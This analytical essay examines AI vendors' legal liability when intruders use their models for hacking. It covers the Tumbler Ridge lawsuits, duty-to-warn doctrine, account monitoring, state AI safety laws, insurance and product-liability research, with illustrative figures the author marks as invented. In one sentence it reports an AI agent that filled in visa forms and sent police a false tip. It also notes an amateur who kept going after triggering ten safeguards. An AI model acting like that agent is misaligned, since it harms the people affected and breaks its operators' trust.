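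The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are the closest match to a case in which the vendor had already flagged the intruder. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but she had opened a second one. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province's own suit alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports OpenAI's response that its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it requires before contacting the police.

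In a motion to dismiss made public on 7 December, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Its other argument in the Florida State cases, that it could not have known the gunman's plans, is much harder to make about a user it had already banned.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also states in its motion that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites the refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked. The families can use the same count to ask how many refusals it takes before a person should look at the account again. The same dispute would arise over an intruder's chat log.

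### A duty to act on the flag

California's therapist rule, from *Tarasoff*, applies only if the therapist can identify the victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some unnamed child, and he killed one. The state's supreme court found that the county had no duty to warn. A manufacturer may be easier to identify than most victims of violence, because its network address is in the log. But it would be asking a court to extend the rule from patients to subscribers and from violence to financial loss.

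New York offers some support for the second. Ramakrishnan discusses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which the state's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who cheated it. The loss was purely economic, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was a risk. Flagging an account gives a vendor similar knowledge about a customer. Still, an employer controls its staff much more than a vendor controls its subscribers.

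Monitoring could also create a duty by itself. Under the Restatement, a company that takes on a safety service can owe care to the people it protects if its carelessness increases their risk or if someone relied on the service. This rule gives the manufacturer little help, because it covers only physical harm and the manufacturer probably didn't know that anyone was monitoring the intruder.

### Why liability might discourage looking

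Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models. Research into a risk can give a claimant evidence that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew it might. Evidence that the developer knew can bring punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers have no comparable regulator, and society depends on them to find the risks because they have most of the expertise.

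Strict liability would not solve this problem. Evidence of causation would cost the developer more, since the claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between a hosted model, which can log its use, and an open-weight release. Victims of a cyberattack involving the open-weight model will struggle to show which model the attacker used, so the riskier release can cost less to defend.

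The article suggests that legislatures could, for example, add extra damages when a developer failed to discover and disclose a harm or to hire independent investigators, but argues that such changes would probably not be enough. It argues instead for regulation that would require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent inspectors checking that they had. This could range from disclosure rules to supervision as close as that of nuclear power. In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought such rules might be premature, but now believes that highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

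The argument is stronger for research before release than for monitoring accounts. Testing a model for an obscure danger may produce only bad news, while monitoring also catches people who steal access, resell it or use up computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their services and publish reports about criminals they have caught, though tort law gives them reasons to keep quiet. But neither has yet lost a case because of such a report, and a large verdict might change their lawyers' advice. Inspection before release would also reveal little about whether staff will act on a flag eight months later, so inspectors would have to return and check a sample of flagged accounts.

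### Why ignorance is a poor defence

A defendant can be negligent over a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't know. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. Constructive knowledge means what a reasonably careful company would have found out. The large vendors all monitor their services for hacking, so a vendor that doesn't would have to explain why it ignored a common and fairly cheap precaution.

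Deliberate ignorance exposes a vendor more than monitoring does. A vendor that suspects a customer of hacking and tells its staff not to open the log risks a finding of wilful blindness, which courts often treat as knowledge.

Monitoring also gives a vendor evidence that it took care. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice will protect them, which they could not say under strict liability. If the vendor did not monitor, the claimant must show what monitoring would have found, which is difficult because the vendor never collected the records.

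### Rules that protect monitoring or reporting

Congress faced almost the same problem with online message boards. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it removed some of them. CompuServe, which did not review posts, had won a similar case in 1991. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A vendor might use that protection against a customer who sues over a ban. Section 230 is unlikely to help against a suit by a hacked firm, because its broader immunity covers information from someone else, and the vendor's own model wrote the code.

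Several other rules cover part of the ground:

- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their own systems for security purposes or share technical signs of an attack. It creates no duty to warn. The Act lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress revived it with a short extension, so vendors can't count on it in the long term.
- The Stored Communications Act lets a service tell the authorities about a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, which a break-in at a factory office usually doesn't. On 3 December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT at all, Bot Mutiny reported.
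- Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from proving negligence by pointing to precautions a company took after the harm. A vendor can therefore tighten its filter after a break-in without admitting that the old one was careless.

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform does not lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith. It is unclear whether an AI assistant qualifies for that protection. English law makes accomplices harder to hold liable, because the claimant generally has to prove that the helper and the wrongdoer shared a common design. A vendor that simply left an account open did not share one.

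None of these rules protects a vendor from a claim that it saw an intruder and did too little.

### The account flagged a week before

Suppose the intruder subscribes directly to the vendor, and his conduct would trigger an ordinary hacking filter a week before he breaks into the manufacturer's systems. Suppose also that a court has already accepted that the vendor owes the manufacturer a duty of care, even though the manufacturer's $4.0m loss is purely financial. The chances of winning in this table are invented.

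| What the vendor did | Effect of the flag | Chance the manufacturer wins | Vendor's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned the account at once | Evidence of care | 5 per cent | $0.2m |
| Saw the flag and waited | Evidence of notice | 40 per cent, plus a 10 per cent chance of $4.0m in punitive damages | $2.0m |
| Never looked | No flag exists | 20 per cent | $0.8m |

A vendor that banned a user could still lose a lawsuit if he came back under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, and the vendor had made no effort to recognise him. It is not realistically exposed to a claim of aiding and abetting, because it stopped helping him. A vendor that never looked for misuse is also safe from that claim unless it was wilfully blind.

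The vendor takes the most risk by waiting to act on a flagged account, though its reason for waiting matters. An investigator may leave an account open for a while to find others connected to it, without wanting the crime to succeed. The vendor could still be negligent if it could have blocked the account's hacking requests in the meantime or warned the manufacturer. Leaving the flag unread for a week is harder to excuse, since an AI agent can break in within a day.

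On these figures, monitoring lowers a vendor's exposure only if the vendor promptly bans more than two in three flagged intruders. With two prompt bans and one delay, it expects to pay $2.4m over three intruders, the same as a vendor that doesn't monitor. Monitoring compares much worse if the vendor that doesn't monitor also keeps no logs, because the manufacturer then can't prove which model the intruder used. If that cuts the manufacturer's chance of winning to 5 per cent, not monitoring costs the vendor $0.2m per intruder, the same as monitoring and promptly banning every one. Any delay then leaves the vendor that monitors worse off, which is Ramakrishnan's point about evidence.

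### What would settle it

The first important ruling could come in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the judge may decide whether OpenAI, which had flagged and banned a user, owed a duty to the people that user later attacked. She may not reach that question, because OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Even if she finds a duty, a hacked firm would still have to persuade another court to extend it to financial loss.

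A statute could do more, and Congress already has two models. Online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and the law largely protects them when they do, but it does not require them to look for it. Under a similar rule for hacking, AI vendors would still be better off not looking for misuse. Banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and they are immune from suits over those reports. The bank model would suit AI vendors better, but courts have generally not let fraud victims sue a bank for failing to report, so Congress would have to expressly allow hacked firms to sue vendors for that failure.

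The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would remove much of the advantage of not monitoring for misuse, because its "should have known" standard does not depend on whether the vendor noticed the intruder. The bill's published terms do not protect a vendor that finds an intruder, closes the account and tells the victim. If Congress added that protection, a vendor that banned intruders immediately would face little legal risk from its own records.

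## Do these rules reward a vendor for resisting misuse?

Banning intruders promptly takes staff and software. A vendor that cared only about money would pay for these only if they saved it more than they cost. The saving depends on how often victims can make the vendor pay, and they probably rarely can, given the obstacles to a hacked firm's claim.

### The vendor's sum

Such a vendor would buy a safeguard if:

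*yearly cost < intrusions prevented × loss per intrusion × chance the vendor has to pay × vendor's share of the loss*

The figures in this and the next part are invented. Suppose a safeguard costs $10m a year and prevents 50 intrusions a year that would each cost the hacked firm $4m. Those firms and their insurers save $200m. Suppose also that the vendor would have had to pay in 2 per cent of cases, counting settlements, and would have paid half the loss in each. The vendor saves 50 × $4m × 0.02 × 0.5, or $2m, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it doesn't buy it.

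A vendor would spend $10m on safeguards that prevent $200m in losses if its chance of losing a case, multiplied by its share of the loss, were more than 5 per cent. A vendor that pays half of each loss would have to lose more than one case in ten for the spending to be worthwhile. If each defendant pays only its own share and juries put 25 per cent of the blame on the vendor, it would have to lose more than one in five.

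Lawyers cost money even when the vendor wins. If ten of the 50 firms sued and each suit cost $0.5m to defend, the safeguard would save another $5m. That brings the saving to $7m, which is still too little. (The later figures leave out defence costs.)

The 2 per cent is a guess about how future courts will rule, since no hacked firm appears to have won anything from a vendor by early December 2026. A vendor might reasonably expect a much higher chance of having to pay for an intrusion that injures hospital patients, because the economic loss rule would not block the patients' claims.

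The 50 intrusions are those the safeguard stops altogether. Suppose it also drives away 20 intruders who then break in with another company's model. Hacked firms save nothing on those 20, but the vendor saves another $0.8m because the claims now go to its competitor. Liability therefore gives a vendor a small reward for sending criminals elsewhere.

### Indemnities and refused customers

Suppose that half of the 50 intruders would have used the products of deployers that have promised to cover the vendor's liability and can afford to. The vendor's saving falls to $1m, and the chance multiplied by the share would have to exceed 10 per cent for the safeguard to pay for itself. If all 50 came through such deployers, the vendor would save nothing and have no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even if it lost every case.

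Deployers would then have a reason to want a better filter. But if 100 deployers split the vendor's $1m of expected liability, each expects to save only $10,000 a year. They could pay extra for a safer model, though each would gain by letting the others pay. A very large deployer could require a better filter in its contract, but most deployers accept the vendor's standard terms.

Filters also turn away honest customers. If losing them reduces the vendor's profit by $3m a year, the safeguard costs the vendor $13m and the threshold rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent. Suppose lawful users also lose $20m worth of work through refusals and delays. The safeguard is still well worth having, because it saves hacked firms $200m and costs everybody else $33m. The vendor, however, counts only a $2m saving against a $13m cost, because most of the harm from both break-ins and refusals falls on others.

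### What vendors have built

Vendors have nevertheless done a good deal to resist misuse. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company introduced safety training specifically against hacking in GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. In April 2026 it opened its programme for verified security workers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved customers get the ordinary models with fewer refusals. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that is trained to refuse less and can look for weaknesses in compiled software without its source code.

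Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI may limit access where it can't see much of how its models are used, for example when a customer has arranged for it to keep no data or when requests come through another company's platform. A deployer that wants the most capable hacking model may therefore have to let the vendor see more of its customers' work.

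OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's later Daybreak programme gives vetted companies its most capable models. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the programme's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos, verifies security testers, bans accounts and publishes threat reports. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it regularly updates its detection methods to reflect how people use its models. These methods include classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse.

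The strictest of these measures protect the strongest models, but the intruders in the recorded cases mostly used ordinary ones. The amateur whose logs OALABS recovered used models at least a generation old.

### Why they built it

No court has ruled against a vendor over an intrusion, so past judgments can't have driven these measures, though fear of future ones could have. In its April announcement, OpenAI said it acted because models were improving quickly, attackers were experimenting with them, and defenders needed access. It didn't mention lawsuits, but a company's lawyers would be very unlikely to let it say publicly that it had added a filter because it feared losing in court.

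A prospectus is a more useful source on a vendor's financial risks, since investors can sue a company that hides an important one. Fortune's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of people using its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists the claims Anthropic expects over harm from its models, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. Ortutay also quotes a concern that goes beyond liability, that models might develop faster than the company's safety measures, leading to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

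Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could damage its competitive position and its relationships with customers, according to EconoTimes.

Regulators have more immediate ways to pressure a vendor than a hacked firm does. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for material on product safety and security, among other subjects, Almazora reports. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal. After Anthropic admitted that one of its agents had filled in visa forms and sent the police a false tip, the White House ordered AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and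 help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. He also cites a report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately planned for the political and public backlash after a major AI incident. Executives who plan for that probably worry more about the federal government than about a $4m claim from a manufacturer.

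Verification also helps a vendor sell. Daybreak's checks allow OpenAI to offer its riskiest abilities to more defenders. If a $10m verification system brought a vendor $15m of extra profit from security companies, it would pay for itself even if nobody ever sued. Reviewing suspicious accounts on an older, cheaper model brings in no extra income. This may explain why verified access has grown so quickly while the amateur could keep going despite triggering ten safeguards.

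A vendor's own aims are harder to separate from its financial interests. Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, and warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue. But profit could explain that decision, since the company was protecting its most valuable property. Its dispute with the US government is better evidence of aims beyond profit. Fortune reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the military permission for all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about a government's lawful uses, not break-ins, but it shows a vendor accepting a serious commercial loss to keep a limit on how people use its models.

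The timing suggests that state law wasn't the main cause either. OpenAI added its first safeguards specifically against hacking in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, although the state had enacted it that September. I think growing hacking ability, political risk and sales to defenders did more to prompt safeguards than the prospect of paying a hacked firm. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributed.

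### State laws and the White House audits

Three states now regulate the largest developers directly, and six companies have made commitments to the White House.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Separate order to disclose rogue-agent incidents immediately |
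| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | None |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Nobody, since they are voluntary |
| Can a hacked firm sue under it? | No | No | No | No |

The fines would not change the vendor's decision in the example. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1m per violation. A vendor that promised the $13m safeguard in its framework and then left it out would save $13m and expect to pay $2m more to hacked firms. Even if the state were certain to catch it, one maximum fine would leave it $10m better off, though a court might count several violations. New York's penalties were originally $10m and $30m, but the legislature cut them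 to $1m and $3m, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The duty to follow a framework is also only as strong as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published frameworks against a detailed list of criteria. The median developer scored 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would still score only 54 per cent.

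Most intrusions fall outside these laws. SB 53, for example, is aimed at catastrophes far larger than a $4m break-in. The definition that applies to its whistleblower rules, in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An intruder who approves each stage of an attack, as the operators in the espionage campaign did, might therefore fall outside that definition however much damage he causes.

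The reports may not help a victim much. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of the bill. Illinois has gone further. Its auditors can have no financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. If an audit found broken promises, a hacked firm could use it as evidence of carelessness, which would make the vendor more likely to have to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported.

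The White House audits will start sooner, but their terms are less certain. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' controls aren't due until a month later. How much the audits help hacked firms will depend on whether those standards cover ordinary account monitoring or only the models' most dangerous abilities.

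Disclosure rules can work without large fines. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data. From 2002 to 2009, the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Companies had to write to every affected customer, which was expensive and embarrassing. SB 53's reports go confidentially to a state emergency agency, which is neither expensive nor embarrassing, so their effect may be smaller.

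### Did insurance make policyholders safer?

Insurers could supply some of the pressure that courts don't, by charging careless companies more, but the evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. In a 2024 survey of 5,000 IT and security managers in 14 countries by the security company Sophos, 97 per cent of those with a policy said their organisation had invested in its defences to improve its insurance position. But Sophos sells such defences, and the survey relied on managers' answers and didn't measure whether fewer intruders got in.

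Studies of insurers are less encouraging. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 235 policies that insurers had filed in New York, Pennsylvania and California. Some insurers adjusted prices for the applicant's security, but others relied mainly on the applicant's size or charged a flat rate, which gives no discount for better security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that insurance had so far done little to improve security. Insurers have since become stricter, particularly about multi-factor authentication, after heavy ransomware losses.

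None of these studies compares similar firms with and without insurance, so they can't show that insurance caused any improvement. Insurers of AI vendors would also have less evidence about which precautions work. Cyber insurers learn this from thousands of claims a year, but there are only a few large AI vendors, and none has a history of paid claims over intrusions.

Insurance can reduce care, because the policyholder no longer bears the whole loss. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examined American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths. It also found that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability to each other, raised deaths by about 6 per cent. That suggests liability makes people more careful, although David Loughran's 2001 RAND study of no-fault laws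 found no significant effect.

### Did product liability make products safer?

Manufacturers have faced strict liability for decades, so their response is the closest available test. In the early 1980s, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed staff at a handful of large manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983). They found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or market pressure did, but taught engineers only that they should be careful, not how careful or about what. A large verdict against an AI vendor might likewise prompt a lot of activity without showing whether the jury wanted a better filter, faster bans or stricter identity checks.

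*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending across manufacturing firms. Higher liability costs went with more spending on product research at low and moderate levels, and with less at very high levels. At the sample average, liability raised research intensity by 15 per cent. Vendors' liability for intrusions is currently near zero, so on this pattern a moderate increase should encourage safety work. But product research isn't the same as safety work, and the firms studied mostly paid for injuries to their own customers, whereas a hacked firm is a stranger to the vendor and can't take its business elsewhere.

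If vendors became liable for everything their deployers' customers did, the vendors might survive comfortably while small security companies lost access to the models. Something similar happened with medical implants. After the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont won most of the cases, but its legal costs were far greater than what it had earned from the implants, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials to many implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, while patenting by the material suppliers did not fall significantly. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials legal protection in 1998.

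Liability can also change what victims do. Since 1994, American makers of small aircraft have generally been free of product liability claims once a plane is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, and that owners and pilots took more care. A firm controls its own systems much as an owner controls a plane, so compensating it in full for a break-in could weaken its reason to repair them. The effect is probably smaller for hacked firms, which would still have to endure the break-in and years of litigation before receiving any money.

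### The sum under four reforms

A reform changes the vendor's incentives most when it raises the chance that the vendor pays. To compare reforms, suppose that intruders using one vendor's model break into 250 firms a year, causing a loss of $4m each time, and that the safeguard would prevent 50 of those intrusions. The safeguard costs the vendor $13m, including lost customers. As before, the vendor's share of a loss is half. These figures are also invented, including the 20 per cent chance of paying under strict liability.

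| Rule | Saving if solvent deployers cover half the claims | Saving without indemnities | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, 2 per cent chance of paying | $1m | $2m | No |
| Mandatory insurance, same chance | $1m | $2m | No |
| Strict liability, 20 per cent chance | $10m | $20m | Only without indemnities |
| Safe harbour under present law | $5m | $10m | No |
| Safe harbour, with strict liability for uncertified vendors | $50m | $100m | Yes |

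Strict liability would make the safeguard worth its cost to the vendor, but only if it covered purely financial losses. If the economic loss rule still applied, the vendor's chance of having to pay would stay close to 2 per cent for most intrusions. If strict liability did cover those losses, the vendor would owe about $80m a year for the 200 intrusions that the safeguard doesn't stop, and would have to raise its prices or leave risky markets.

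A vendor might also refuse too much. Suppose a blunter filter would stop ten more intrusions, which would have cost the hacked firms $40m. The vendor would save $4m and lose another $3m of profit, so it would adopt the filter even if lawful users lost another $60m of work. A judge in a negligence case could count that $60m and decide that a careful vendor needn't use the filter.

**A safe harbour with audits** would free the vendor from liability for all 250 intrusions if it installed the safeguard the auditors require. Under present law that protection is worth at most $10m, less than the safeguard costs, so a vendor that cared only about money would not join. The protection becomes valuable only if uncertified vendors face serious liability, so Ball's plan needs something close to the tort system he distrusts, at least for vendors that refuse to join. The plan also would not help hacked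 firms if the auditors checked tests for biological weapons but not how the company handles suspicious accounts.

Mandatory insurance doesn't change a large vendor's financial incentive to prevent misuse, because a correctly priced premium falls by exactly the amount that a safeguard would save an uninsured vendor. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, want premiums to depend on safety standards and certification, so that careful developers pay less. This would show the vendor more clearly what carelessness costs without raising that cost. If the insurer can't tell whether a safeguard works, it would offer no discount, and the vendor would be worse off for buying the safeguard.

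Insurance matters more for a small deployer. In the earlier example, a deployer with only $0.5m had no reason to spend $100,000 a year on monitoring that would halve a 10 per cent chance of a $4.0m claim. If it had to insure against the full loss, monitoring would cut a fair premium from $400,000 to $200,000, so the deployer would buy it. The premium might still put the deployer out of business.

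A ban on passing the loss down by contract does almost nothing under present law, where it raises the vendor's saving from the safeguard from $1m to $2m. Under strict liability it raises the saving from $10m to $20m, which is more than the safeguard costs. The ban would therefore matter most when combined with another reform.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, combines the two. It would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes, cancel contracts that force others to indemnify them, and forbid forced arbitration. One of its definitions of a catastrophe is $1bn of property damage in one event or over any 12 months. The 250 intrusions in the example cost $1bn in a year, so a vendor could be strictly liable for a series of ordinary break-ins. But most of that $1bn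 is lost profit and clean-up costs, which a court might not count as property damage.

The model bill also exempts deployers from its strict liability, even though they sign up the customers and can often check them more cheaply than the vendor can. If a deployer no longer has to indemnify the vendor either, only ordinary negligence law gives it a legal reason to turn away a suspicious customer. A narrower ban could cancel the indemnity only for the vendor's own share of the blame. The vendor and deployer would then divide a judgment according to fault, and both would have a reason to look for intruders.
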